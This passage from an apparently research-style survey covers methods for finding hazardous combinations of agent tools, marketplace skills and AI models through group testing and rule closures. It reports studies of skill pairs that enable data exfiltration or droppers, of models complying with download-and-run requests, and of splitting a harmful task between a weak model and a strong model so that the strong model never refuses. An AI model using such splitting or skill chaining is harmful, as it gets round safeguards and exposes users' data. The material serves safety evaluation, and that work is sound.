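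*Optimal Query Complexity for Reconstructing Hypergraphs* (2010) calls such a test an *additive query*. It returns the total weight of all the combinations inside the tested set, which is a count when every weight is one. Counts help much less in Dorfman's problem, where each hazard is a single item, because yes-or-no tests are already efficient there and no small hazards hide larger ones. Aldridge and colleagues report that counts reduce the best possible number of tests for that problem by a factor of about log *s*.

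In the running example, a count has six possible values, from zero to five, so it carries at most 2.58 bits. The counting bound therefore falls from 60 tests to 23.

### Writing a score as a sum

Suppose an agent has a mail reader, a file search tool and an email sender, and the score is the number of confidential documents that reach an outsider. With only the mail reader and the sender, the agent leaks two documents. With only file search and the sender, it leaks three. With all three tools, it leaks nine. The two pairs account for five of these, so the other four need all three tools. Those four might be encrypted files whose password is in the inbox.

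The *Möbius representation* writes any score in this way, as a sum of contributions from sets of items. If *f*(*S*) is the score with the set *S* switched on, and *F*(*T*) is the contribution of a set *T*, then

*f*(*S*) = sum of *F*(*T*) over all sets *T* contained in *S*

The contribution of three tools is the score with all three on, minus the scores of the three pairs, plus the scores of the single tools, minus the score with everything off. Here that gives 9 − (2 + 3 + 0) + 0 − 0 = 4. An evaluator could never find this contribution from a yes-or-no verdict for "any leak". With scores, *s* is the number of sets whose contribution isn't zero, and *r* is the size of the largest such set.

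Some researchers already score agents on different sets of tools. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, ran an agent with about 130 of the 256 possible subsets of eight tools and measured how much its answer changed. Each tool then gets an importance score, its *Shapley value*, which divides each contribution equally among the tools in the set. In the example above, the mail reader gets 2.33, file search 2.83 and the sender 3.83. Three tools that each leaked that many documents alone would get the same values. Shapley values therefore can't identify combinations, which Horovicz lists as a limitation. The method also samples a fixed share of all subsets, and half the subsets of 40 tools is about 550 billion.

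### Splitting, discarding and subtracting

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that find the contributions without trying every subset. The algorithms sort the possible combinations into *bins* by whether they include any tool from a chosen group. The evaluator switches that group off to measure the total contribution of the combinations that avoid it, then subtracts this from the previous total to get the contribution of the rest. If a bin's total is zero, the evaluator discards every combination in it.

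The table shows the fully adaptive version, which splits on one tool at a time, applied to four tools. Tools C and D together contribute 3, and tools A, B and D together contribute 2, but the evaluator doesn't know this at the start.

| Test | Tools on | Score | Known part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 5 | 0 | total: 5 |
| 2 | B, C, D | 3 | 0 | without A: 3; with A: 2 |
| 3 | C, D | 3 | 0 | with B but not A: 0, discard |
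| 4 | D | 0 | 0 | D alone: 0, discard |
| 5 | C | 0 | 0 | found: C and D contribute 3 |
| 6 | A, C, D | 3 | 3 | with A but not B: 0, discard |
| 7 | A, B, D | 2 | 0 | with A, B and C: 0, discard |
| 8 | A, B | 0 | 0 | found: A, B and D contribute 2 |

In test 6, a score is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. The verdict would be "harmful" because of C and D, whatever A contributes. The evaluator can subtract the 3 already known from the score and learn that A adds nothing in that set.

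With more tools, the algorithm splits on groups and halves them, as in the search for a single combination. It needs O(*sr* log(*n*/*r*)) tests, where O means "at most this much, up to a constant factor". Erginbas and colleagues prove that no method can beat this by more than a factor of about log *s*.

For triples among 40 tools, the algorithm divides the tools into three blocks of 13 or 14. Finding each member takes one test of its block and four halvings, and up to two more tests show that a block has no members left. Each triple therefore needs at most 17 splits. With five triples, at most five bins are active at any level, which gives the total of 78 tests. The final zero scores also prove that the list is complete, so the evaluator needs no separate safe sets.

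The number of tests still grows with the number of hazards. The earlier example, where one tool from each of three kinds forms a hazard, has 125 hazardous triples. The same calculation allows about 1,400 tests for it, whereas substituting tools of the same kind needed at most 135 yes-or-no tests.

The second algorithm saves time by splitting every bin on the same group in each round. It takes O(*sr*² log(*n*/*r*)) tests in O(*r*² log(*n*/*r*)) rounds, so the number of rounds does not depend on the number of hazards. (The detailed proof has log *n* in place of log(*n*/*r*), which matters little when *r* is small.) The groups must be chosen so that knowing which groups a combination touches is enough to identify its members. For triples among 40 tools, the evaluator can place the tools on a seven-by-seven grid and use as groups the rows, the columns and the diagonals in both directions, wrapping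 around at the edges. Each tool is then in four groups and shares at most one with any other tool, so a triple touches at most three of the four groups that contain any tool outside it. These 28 groups give 28 rounds and at most 133 tests.

In simulations with exact scores on random combinations, the number of tests grew as the theory predicts for both algorithms. Erginbas and colleagues also ran the fully adaptive version, again with exact scores, on nine electronic circuits and nine metabolic networks, where the combinations overlap in realistic ways. The largest metabolic network has 1,877 compounds and 38 reactions, each involving up to 331 compounds. For a problem of that size, *sr* log₂(*n*/*r*) is about 31,000, while the worst-case lower bound for yes-or-no tests is about 10³⁴, ignoring constants.

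*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method that fixes every test in advance and needs on the order of *sr* log *n* tests. The method looks for bins that contain a single contribution. Switching off another group of tools either removes such a contribution completely or leaves it unchanged, so a bin whose total drops by only part of its value must contain several. Subtracting an identified contribution from other bins may leave another contribution alone in its bin. The guarantee holds only as the number of items grows without limit, and it assumes that the contributing sets are placed uniformly at random. Hazards that share a few powerful tools would violate that assumption.

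### Whether harm scores add up

Both 2026 algorithms assume that a bin totals zero only if it contains no contributions. This assumption can be false even in a monotone system. Suppose the mail reader and file search can each reach the same single document, and the sender can leak it. The score is 1 when the sender is on with either of the other tools, and still 1 when all three are on. Switching off the mail reader when all three are on therefore leaves the score unchanged, so the algorithms discard every combination that includes it, even though the mail reader and sender are hazardous together.

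Contributions can also be negative. If a filter blocks a leak of two documents, the filter, the reader and the sender together contribute −2. With all three on, the score is zero, and the algorithm stops after one test without finding the hazard. Kang and colleagues give a similar example from a model that rates film reviews. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" each have a negative contribution, but the pair has a large positive one. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM* that adding tools sometimes lowers an agent's success rate because the agent has more choices.

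The number of contributions may also be large. Kang and colleagues examined three machine-learning models with about 20 inputs each and found that a few thousand contributions reproduced the scores almost exactly. That is a small share of the roughly one million possible sets but far more than the five in the running example, and the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of contributions.

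The most obvious harm score for an agent is the share of runs that cause harm, but these shares don't add. Two independent hazards that each cause harm in 30% of runs cause it in 51% together, not 60%. The logarithm of the share of safe runs does add, because the safe shares for independent hazards multiply (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). But the hazards aren't independent if the agent stops after its first leak or chooses between two ways of causing one.

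### The cost of measuring a score

Noise is a bigger obstacle, because counting hazards means distinguishing one from two, or four from five, rather than just none from at least one. A yes-or-no verdict takes 20 runs if a hazard causes harm in 30% of them. The table gives the approximate number of runs needed for a count to keep the chance of error below 0.1% in either direction, assuming independent hazards.

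| Number of hazards to tell apart | Share of harmful runs | Runs per test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0% or 30% | 20 |
| 1 or 2 | 30% or 51% | 200 |
| 4 or 5 | 76% or 83% | 1,200 |

Even at 200 runs per test, the 78 tests would take 15,600 runs. The yes-or-no search with eight designed safe sets takes about 1,400.

The problem is worse in the 24-tool example. The first of its 12 tests enables 31 known hazardous pairs, so only about one run in 63,000 would be safe. Detecting one more hazard in that test would take more than 20 million runs, whereas repeating each of the 4,095 yes-or-no tests 20 times would take about 82,000 runs in total.

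Li, Sangwan and colleagues (2026), in *The Noisy Quantitative Group Testing Problem*, work out the effect of noise on counts of single defective items. If random noise with variance σ² is added to each count, the number of tests needed is on the order of

*s* log(*n*/*s*) / log(1 + *s*/σ²)

Raising the variance from *s* to 10*s* increases this about sevenfold. They also study counts in which each defective item has a fixed chance of not registering, which is closer to an agent that sometimes behaves safely. The number of tests then grows as *s* log(*n*/*s*), the same rate as for yes-or-no tests, so counts no longer save a factor of log *s*.

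The 2026 algorithms for combinations have no noise-tolerant version, and Erginbas and colleagues list this as an open problem. If the evaluator misestimates one contribution, the error carries over into every total from which they later subtract it. The 2024 method has a noise-tolerant version, but its proof also assumes that all contributions have the same size.

Counts are more practical when one run can show several hazards separately. For example, an evaluator could put a different marked record in each private source and check which records leak. This works only if the agent tends to leak everything it can in a single run.

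### Starting from the tools the agent called

Using a transcript takes no extra work, because the evaluator already has to examine each run for harm. Suppose an agent with 40 tools causes harm and its transcript shows calls to six of them. The evaluator tests those six alone. If they are still harmful, one test has narrowed the search from 40 tools to six. The evaluator then switches the six off one at a time, restoring a tool only if the harm disappears without it. This finds a hazardous combination in at most six more tests, whereas repeatedly halving the full list takes up to 20 tests, including checks.

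The transcript leaves only 20 possible triples out of 9,880, which gives about nine bits of information, while a verdict gives at most one. For longer lists of called tools, halving the list is better than removing tools one at a time. With 16 called tools, halving takes at most 14 tests.

For five triples with no tools in common, the search with transcripts takes 48 tests:

- Five tests produce a harmful run for each triple, with one tool from every known triple switched off.
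- Each triple then takes up to seven tests to isolate, or 35 in total.
- The eight designed safe sets show that no other triples remain.

The 48 tests are fewer than the counting bound of 60 because the bound assumes each test returns a single bit. The number of runs falls similarly, from 1,400 without transcripts to about 540. About 23 of the tests are safe and need 20 runs each, while the harmful ones need 3.3 on average.

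The evaluator must test the six tools alone because an item can contribute to the hazard without being called. A permission never appears as a tool call, and the instructions in one skill may change how the agent uses another. If the six tools alone are safe, the evaluator leaves them on and uses halving to find which of the other 34 items the hazard also requires.

### Called tools that are unnecessary

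*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that agents often call tools even when the model could answer directly. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine 221 transcripts of agents answering research questions. The model judged that 68.0% of the calls could be removed or merged with another, and that 82.8% of the transcripts contained at least one such call. Nobody reran the agents without those calls to check. Even if most of an agent's calls to a tool are redundant, it may still need that tool for the others.

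Luo and colleagues switched tools off and reran the agents. How often agents called a tool predicted whether it was necessary with 66.8% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for a model trained on the results of switching tools off. In one case, an agent with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It used the command line in 31% of runs, but removing the command line made no measurable difference because the agent could read a copy of the logs in cloud storage. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%. These were benign tasks, but transcripts of an attacker's task would probably contain similar unnecessary calls.

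Comparing several transcripts can rule out some of these tools before any further tests. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, collected successful runs from three models, identified the tools that appeared in every run, and removed them to make the task impossible. Human reviewers agreed that the task was impossible in 94.7% of 283 cases. Of the 15 errors, eight happened because another tool could do the same job, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary. The reviewers judged each removed set as a whole, so some of the tools in it may have been unnecessary for the task. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how many necessary tools the method missed.

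For hazards, this comparison works only if the runs cause harm in the same way. Two harmful runs that use different triples may have no tool in common. Interchangeable tools cause the same problem. If either of two file readers can supply the data for a leak, there are two hazardous combinations, and the comparison could drop both readers from the list. Testing the remaining tools together would reveal the mistake, because they would be safe without a reader.

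### Why safe runs add nothing

In a monotone system, a reliable "safe" verdict rules out every combination of the tools that were enabled, whether or not the agent called them. The transcript can't rule out any more combinations, but it can give reason to doubt the verdict. If the agent never opened the attacker's message, the run is poor evidence that the tools are safe, and the evaluator needs a better scenario.

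Transcripts therefore don't reduce the number of safe sets needed to show that a list is complete. In the 24-tool example, a harmful run could reveal the unknown six-tool combination if the agent used it. But an agent that can cause the harm with two tools has little reason to use six, so the evaluator may still have to test thousands of sets that contain no known pair.

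## A registry of agent skills: 211,575 pairs to check

Pooling saves few tests when hazards are common, as they may be in a real marketplace of agent skills. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 8,600 of 211,575 pairs of skills are risky. Locating that many pairs takes at least 52,000 yes-or-no tests, about a quarter of the number needed to test every pair. Testing sets of capabilities instead of skills avoids most of this work, because the study's eight capabilities form only 256 sets. The accuracy of the results then depends on how accurately each skill's capabilities are labeled.

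### From 1,520 skills to 47,075 flagged pairs

The SkillReact study tried to download all 5,128 skills its crawler found on ClawHub and obtained 1,520. Retrying 286 failed downloads recovered 269, so faults in the download tool seem to explain most of those failures. The skills still missing may differ from those obtained.

A scanner searched each skill's instructions and code for text indicating any of eight capabilities, labelled the skill accordingly, and compared the labels with ten forbidden patterns. On their own, 869 skills matched a pattern. The other 651 matched none, and they form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of those pairs (22.25%), the two skills' combined capabilities matched at least one pattern. The last column of the table gives the results of a human audit.

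| Pattern | Capabilities | Pairs flagged | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | read files, send to network | 33,708 | 2 of 20 |
| Environment exfiltration | read environment settings, send to network | 17,808 | 5 of 20 |
| Credential theft | access credentials, send to network | 13,568 | 5 of 20 |
| Lethal trifecta | access credentials, read files, send to network | 6,996 | 5 of 20 |
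| System reconnaissance | read system information, send to network | 2,968 | 3 of 20 |
| Privilege escalation | read environment settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 of 20 |
| Persistent backdoor | write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 of 20 |
| Dropper | send to network, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 of 20 |
| Lateral movement | access credentials, send to network, start programs | 779 | 2 of 20 |
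| Reverse shell | receive from network, start programs | 56 | 1 of 20 |

Each of the three patterns with three capabilities contains one of the shorter patterns, so removing them would not change which pairs of skills the scanner flags. The other seven patterns are all pairs of capabilities. Two skills are enough to supply two capabilities, so under these rules any unsafe set of individually safe skills contains an unsafe pair. Checking larger sets would add nothing unless the rules included a new pattern that needs three capabilities.

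### How many flagged pairs are risky

Two skills can have both capabilities without being dangerous together, and the scanner can also misidentify capabilities. For example, it counts a web address in a skill's code as network access, and it can match a sentence such as "no API keys needed". Wang and colleagues therefore audited 200 matches, each a pair of skills flagged for one pattern, with 20 matches per pattern. Two language models produced assessments, and a person then judged every match. A match was valid if both capabilities were real and the risk was plausible.

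The reviewer accepted 39 of the 200. Weighting each pattern by how often it occurs gives a validity rate of 18.2%, with a 95% interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. Applying that rate to the 47,075 flagged pairs gives 8,567 risky pairs, or 4.05% of all pairs.

This last step has to assume that a pair's matches are either all valid or all invalid, because the audit judged individual matches and many pairs match several patterns. Of the 78,878 matches, about 14,400 should be valid. The share of all pairs that are risky would be 6.78% if each valid match belonged to a different pair, but it could be below 4.05% if valid matches cluster in pairs that match several patterns.

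The estimate also depends heavily on a few judgements. Data exfiltration accounts for 43% of all matches, and the reviewer accepted only two of the 20 reviewed in that category. One more acceptance would have added about 1,000 risky pairs to the estimate. The reviewer saw both models' verdicts before deciding and upheld all 159 verdicts on which the models agreed, so the verdicts may have influenced the reviewer's decisions. No second person repeated the audit.

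Li and colleagues generated similar candidates by linking skills with coarse risk tags, then drew 500 at random and attacked each on three agent frameworks. The attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time, close to the 18.2% from the audit. But the rate was 40.8% on one framework and 1.6% on another, so the share of risky pairs depends greatly on the agent that runs them.

### Trials on live models

Wang and colleagues also checked whether models would act on some of the flagged combinations. The main trials used the dropper pattern, in which an agent downloads a program and runs it. They gave a model the text of two real skills, asked it directly to download and run a script, and recorded the commands it issued. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and then ran the script in 36 of them.

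Other models responded differently to the same request. In a repeat with nine trials per model, Haiku 4.5 issued the full chain every time, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Six models from other developers, which could only reply in text, varied from complying fully in one of nine trials to doing so in all nine.

A control kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. It used the same six text-only models, with three runs each.

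| Installed skills | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the pair | 11 or 12 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no skills installed, which would not happen in a monotone system. The request already described the whole attack, so the models did not need the skills to comply. These trials therefore measure how willing a model is to follow a harmful instruction. They don't show that the flagged pair is a hazardous combination, because removing one of its skills did not prevent the harm. The control did not include Haiku 4.5, whose results might have differed.

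*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 cases, each pairing a skill that finds a target, such as a device or a file, with one that can act on it. Across nine models, harm occurred in none of the runs with only the finding skill, 1.4% of those with only the acting skill and 33.6% of those with both. The prompt in these runs did not tell the agent to chain the skills. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which counted a run as harmful only if the agent acted on the target that the finding skill had found. The models again differed widely, from no harmful runs for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

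These trials suggest that an evaluator should test combinations of skills on tasks that require those skills, and repeat the tests for each model. If a request spells out the attack, every set of skills can look equally dangerous.

### Why pooling saves so little

Suppose an evaluator wants to locate the risky pairs by running an agent. There are 651 skills (*n* = 651), about 8,567 hazardous combinations (*s* = 8,567), and two skills in each (*r* = 2). The counting bound is

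log₂ C(211,575, 8,567) ≈ 51,700

Even if every verdict is correct, the evaluator therefore needs at least about 52,000 tests, compared with 211,575 for testing every pair. The audit's interval gives a bound of between about 36,000 and 70,000 tests, so the largest possible reduction is between threefold and sixfold. In the running example, the crude method takes 178 times as many tests as the bound.

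The saving is small because a test with many skills turned on is almost certain to come back harmful. Twenty skills form 190 pairs, about eight of them risky on average. If the risky pairs were scattered at random, a test of 20 skills would come back safe only about once in 2,600 tries. The most informative tests would have only six skills turned on and a 54% chance of coming back safe.

A simple plan gets within a factor of two of the bound. The 651 skills can form 70,525 groups of three so that every pair is in exactly one group, an arrangement called a Steiner triple system. The evaluator tests every group and then tests the three pairs in each harmful one. If risky pairs are scattered at random, about 12% of the groups are harmful, and the plan takes about 95,000 tests.

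That plan needs two rounds. If all the tests must be fixed in advance, pooling may not help at all. A test of a set of skills is a pool in Dorfman's sense, with the pairs among those skills as the items. *Individual Testing is Optimal for Nonadaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime* (2018) proves that when each item has the same fixed chance of being defective, no fixed list of tests beats testing the items one by one as their number grows. Adaptive plans can still save tests in that case if few enough items are defective. *Modelling the Utility of Group Testing for Public Health Surveillance* (2021) gives the classical limit. If the tester has to identify every defective item, pooling stops helping once about 38% of items are defective.

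Aldridge and colleagues say that a constant share of defective items may be more realistic for many applications than a share that shrinks towards zero. The choice of assumption makes a large difference for a growing marketplace. ClawHub had more than 65,000 skills by June 2026, or about 2.1 billion pairs. If 4.05% of those pairs were risky, the counting bound would exceed 500 million tests.

The scanner helps more than pooling does. If it flags every risky pair, the evaluator can test the 47,075 flagged pairs one by one, which takes fewer tests than the counting bound of 52,000. This is consistent with the bound because the scanner has already ruled out most of the possible answers. For the flagged pairs alone, the bound is about 32,000 tests, so pooling could save at most a third of the remaining tests.

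Hazards are much rarer under a stricter definition, which counts only harmful chains in which an agent would actually pass data from one skill to another. Li and colleagues found 612 such chains among 13,598 skills. If each chain were a single pair and the list were complete, the counting bound would be about 11,400 tests for 92 million pairs, so finding the hazards could take about 8,000 times fewer tests than checking every pair. However, Li and colleagues do not claim to have found them all, since nobody knows how many harmful chains exist.

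### Eight capabilities instead of 651 skills

An evaluator can also treat the eight capabilities as the items (*n* = 8). Testing all 256 sets of them covers every possibility, even if the system isn't monotone. The number of tests stays the same however many skills the marketplace adds, because each new skill only needs a set of labels.

If the system is monotone, confirming the seven shortest patterns takes just 11 tests. Seven of them check that each forbidden pair of capabilities is harmful. The other four check that these largest safe sets are safe:

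- everything except sending to the network and starting programs
- sending to the network, receiving from it and writing files
- starting programs, reading files, accessing credentials and reading system information
- sending to the network and starting programs

An evaluator can't run a capability directly, only a skill that has it. To test "read files" with "send to network", the evaluator has to choose one skill for each, and the result may not hold for other skills with the same labels. The audit accepted only two of 20 data exfiltration matches. At that rate, a randomly chosen pair would test as safe nine times out of ten, and an evaluator who applied that result to every pair of this kind would wrongly clear the roughly 3,400 risky ones. If the chosen pair tested as harmful, the evaluator would block about 30,000 harmless pairs along with the risky ones. The evaluator would have to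 test about 29 randomly chosen pairs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one risky pair.

The scanner's labels are often doubtful. Wang and colleagues compared them with a language model's labels on a sample of 50 skills, scoring agreement on a scale where zero is no better than chance and one is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.17 across the eight capabilities. It was 0.50 for sending to the network but only 0.03 for reading files, and the data exfiltration pattern depends on both capabilities.

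False labels cause false alarms, but the scanner can also miss a capability and so hide a hazardous pair. If it missed one real capability in ten at random, it would miss 19% of the hazardous pairs, because it flags a pair only when both labels are present. Testing more sets of capabilities wouldn't reveal these hazards, since the mistake is in assigning skills to sets. The audit can't show how often the scanner misses capabilities, because it sampled only flagged pairs.

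More detailed labels reduce false alarms but can exclude real hazards. Li and colleagues record what data each skill takes in and produces, whether the agent can see the output, and whether it can supply the input. On 1,062 popular skills, this left 13 candidate chains, and all 13 worked on at least one framework. Without the requirement that the agent can see the output, there were 126 candidates, and attacks on them succeeded 40% of the time. That is about 50 working chains per framework on average, so that requirement must have excluded more than 30 working chains.

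### Computing hazards from known rules

Spera's formal model is a general way to treat capabilities as items. It uses a list of rules, which Spera calls a *capability hypergraph*, to specify which capabilities together yield another. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set of capabilities is safe if the rules never lead from it to a forbidden one.

Three capabilities, *a*, *b* and *f*, are enough to prove that two safe sets can be unsafe together. Suppose *f* is forbidden and the only rule is that *a* and *b* together give *f*. An agent with only *a* or only *b* is safe, but an agent with both gains *f*. This could not happen if every rule had a single prerequisite, because one of the two separate agents could already have gained any capability that the combined agent gains.

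The *closure* of a set is everything an agent can reach from it. A program computes it by applying every rule whose prerequisites are all present, adding the results and repeating until nothing changes. This takes time proportional to the size of the rule list.

Two rules are enough to describe how the office agent comes to email salary figures. File search and the archive opener together give access to the figures, and that access plus the email sender gives a leak. The closure of all three tools contains the leak, but the closure of any two doesn't, so the three tools are a hazardous combination. Each rule has only two prerequisites, but a hazardous combination can include more tools than any single rule has prerequisites, because the result of one rule can be a prerequisite of another.

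This example took four closure computations, matching the *r* + 1 tests that confirm a combination in a monotone system. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean that a fast method is unlikely to exist. But the closure method is fast, so the statement can't be right unless every problem in coNP has a fast method.

The error in the proof is a borrowed result, that recognising a *minimal hitting set* is coNP-complete. A hitting set contains at least one member of every group in a collection, and it is minimal if no member can be left out. *Transversal Rank, Conformality and Enumeration* (2026) gives a fast check, with a running time proportional to the size of the collection times the size of the set.

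Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is the hard part. In the earlier example with three kinds of tool, the 125 hazardous triples are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the three groups. *Lower Bounds for Minimal-Transversal Enumeration of Bounded-Dimension Hypergraphs* (2026) reports a proof by Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa that no algorithm can list all minimal hitting sets in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and the list. The proof relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Because Spera's construction turns any hitting-set problem into a set of capability rules, the same limit applies to listing hazardous combinations of the original items.

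This limit matters for large combinations. For 40 tools and combinations of up to three, a program can compute the closures of all 10,700 sets, which should take seconds. Eight capabilities form only 256 sets. An evaluator who only wants to approve one agent's tools needs a single closure and no list. Wang and colleagues propose a simple case of this, an install-time checker that combines the capabilities of the installed skills and compares them with the ten patterns in less than a millisecond.

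*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) shows that these rule lists are equivalent to programs in a simple form of Datalog, a database query language. Existing database methods can therefore update the results when a developer adds or removes a rule, without starting again. The paper also proves that the framework can express only monotone hazards, so the framework can't describe a tool that blocks a harm.

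### Finding hazards that the rules omit

Computing hazards from rules takes no runs of the AI system, but the results are correct only if the rules are. Wang and colleagues took their ten patterns from earlier security work, so their scanner can't detect any other kind of hazard. To find a new pattern, someone has to notice the danger in advance or run an agent and see the harm.

Spera reports that 42.6% of agent records across two public collections have joint prerequisites, most of them harmless (95% interval: 39.4% to 45.8%). The share was 47.4% in the first collection and 36.5% in the second. An automatic rule identified the joint prerequisites in the first collection, and results for two further collections were still pending. Spera's later paper attributes the same percentage to 900 sessions of a telecoms system with 12 capabilities, so the origin of the data is unclear.

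An evaluator can use the known rules to greatly shorten the search for unknown ones. The scanner left 164,500 pairs unflagged, and the combined capabilities of each pair fit inside at least one of the four largest safe sets listed above. For each set, the evaluator switches on every skill whose labels fit inside it and tests those skills together. These four tests cover every unflagged pair without switching on both skills in any flagged pair.

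If the system is monotone, four safe verdicts would clear all 164,500 pairs. A harmful verdict would mean that the rules omit a hazard or that a skill is mislabelled, and repeated halving would then find a responsible pair in about 20 more tests. These tests run the actual skills, so they can catch labelling mistakes.

The weakness of this plan is that its tests are large. An agent with hundreds of skills may never use the two that are hazardous together, so a safe verdict could be an elicitation failure. Testing randomly chosen unflagged pairs avoids that problem but gives a weaker result. If 300 of them showed no harm and every verdict was right, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unflagged pairs are hazardous, which still allows for more than 1,600 hazardous pairs.

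## Combinations of separate models, and abilities inside one model

A hazardous combination can also consist of whole AI models, or of abilities within one model. A list of models keeps growing, and one new release added to a list of 40 creates 40 new pairs and 780 new triples. A list of abilities may be short, but an evaluator has no exact way to switch an ability off. If a method leaves 70% of a necessary ability in place, an evaluator searching with it will almost always conclude that the harm doesn't require that ability.

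### Models that are safe only apart

A strong model may have the skill for a harmful task but refuse to do it, while a weak model may agree but lack the skill. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whether using both models would get around these limits. The strong model received only harmless requests, which it had no reason to refuse.

The strong models were three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3. The weak ones were three Llama 2 models, two models from Mistral and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The table gives the success rates of one pair for each type of task. Each single-model figure is the better of two attempts, one with a single request and one in which the same model did every step. DALL-E 3 made only the first attempt because its editing function was not available.

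| Task | Pair | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Explicit images | Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 | 12% | 1% | 54% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Posts manipulating two simulated users | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 33.7% |

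The image figures come from the most successful of three sets of captions; the other two reached 14% and 30%. For posts aimed at one simulated user, the pair did only slightly better than Mistral 7B alone (71.7% compared with 68.0%).

Whether a pair counts as a hazardous combination depends on the success rate the evaluator treats as harmful. On the code task, Jones and colleagues tested 15 pairs of one weak and one strong model. At a 20% threshold, both Mistral models are harmful alone, and only the three pairs with Llama 2 70B are hazardous combinations. At 30%, no single model is harmful, but seven pairs are.

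The results have some weaknesses. Language models wrote most of the tasks, and GPT-4 played the users in the manipulation test and graded everything except the images. The success rates are also weak evidence about current models, because Jones and colleagues ran the strong models in April and May 2024. They found that success generally rose when either model in a pair was more capable, and they expected the risk to grow.

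Later work supports the general concern. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that attackers will have both a weak open model without safeguards and a strong proprietary one. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that an open model can become better at harmful tasks by training on a stronger model's harmless answers. Withdrawing a strong model therefore may not fully remove the abilities it provided, because other models may already have learned from it.

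### What one new model adds

When a developer releases a model, every new hazardous combination must include it. With *n* models already on the list, the release adds *n* pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 triples. For *n* = 40, that is 40 pairs and 780 triples, or 821 new candidates including the new model by itself. Growing the list from 40 models to 60 would add 990 pairs and 24,340 triples in total.

The number of tests can be much smaller. Sets of models should be monotone, meaning that adding a model never makes a hazardous set safe, because a person can ignore the extra model. If the evaluator has already shown that the 40 earlier models are safe together, one test with all 41 available is enough to show whether the new model creates a hazardous combination.

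If the earlier models include five hazardous triples with no members in common, as in the running example, three tests are enough. The new model stays on in all three, and each test switches off a different member of every known triple. Each earlier model is off in at most one test, so any two are both on in at least one. If all three verdicts are safe, the new model is safe in combination with any one or two of the earlier models. If a verdict is harmful, halving finds a new hazardous combination in at most 14 more tests.

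These savings depend on large tests being reliable, which is doubtful for models. An agent with 36 tools can choose among them during a run, but someone with 36 models has to work out which to use for what. Jones and colleagues wrote a separate procedure for each type of task and applied it to one pair at a time. On the code task, they collected 300 outputs per pair. At that rate, testing 40 new pairs would take 12,000 outputs, as many as the whole code experiment, and the 780 new triples would take another 234,000.

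The evaluator also doesn't control most of the models. Providers limit how fast outsiders can query their models, so testing a single strong model took days in the manipulation test. Some models are private, so the evaluator may not know they exist. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so the list of models can grow but rarely shrinks.

### When old safe verdicts still hold

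A new release doesn't invalidate earlier safe verdicts, since they concern sets that don't include it. An evaluator can reuse them under three conditions:

- **The models are unchanged.** The files of an open model stay the same, but a provider can update a hosted model at any time. Each new version is a new item, and so is each fine-tuned copy of an open model.
- **The harm is the same.** A verdict about hacking scripts says nothing about manipulation.
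- **Nobody has found a better way to use the models.** An improved method can turn a safe verdict into an elicitation failure, even though the models are the same.

Finding one model safe doesn't show that a similar model is safe, even a weaker one. On the code task, Llama 2 7B succeeded in up to 11% of attempts when paired with a Claude model, while the larger Llama 2 13B never exceeded 4%. The 13B model refused about 84% of the time and the 7B model less than half the time, so the evaluator would have to compare refusal rates as well as skill.

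*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that there may be no pattern to rely on. It constructs two numbered families of agents, all safe alone, in which an agent from one family is unsafe with an agent from the other only if their numbers match. With 100 agents in each family, every agent is safe with 99 agents of the other family and unsafe with one.

Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep re-evaluating a model as long as it is in use, because each new system creates new combinations. A list of hazards can therefore be complete only for the models available on a given date.

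### Abilities have no exact switch

An evaluator might also want to know which of a single model's abilities a harm depends on, such as knowledge of biology, programming skill or long-term planning. An ability is harder to switch off than a tool, because a model's knowledge and skills are spread across the same billions of numbers, called *parameters*. There are three common ways to approximate switching off an ability.

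*Filtering* means removing documents on a subject from the training data and training a new model on the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology related to biological weapons, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the knowledge with *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, and showed no damage to unrelated abilities.

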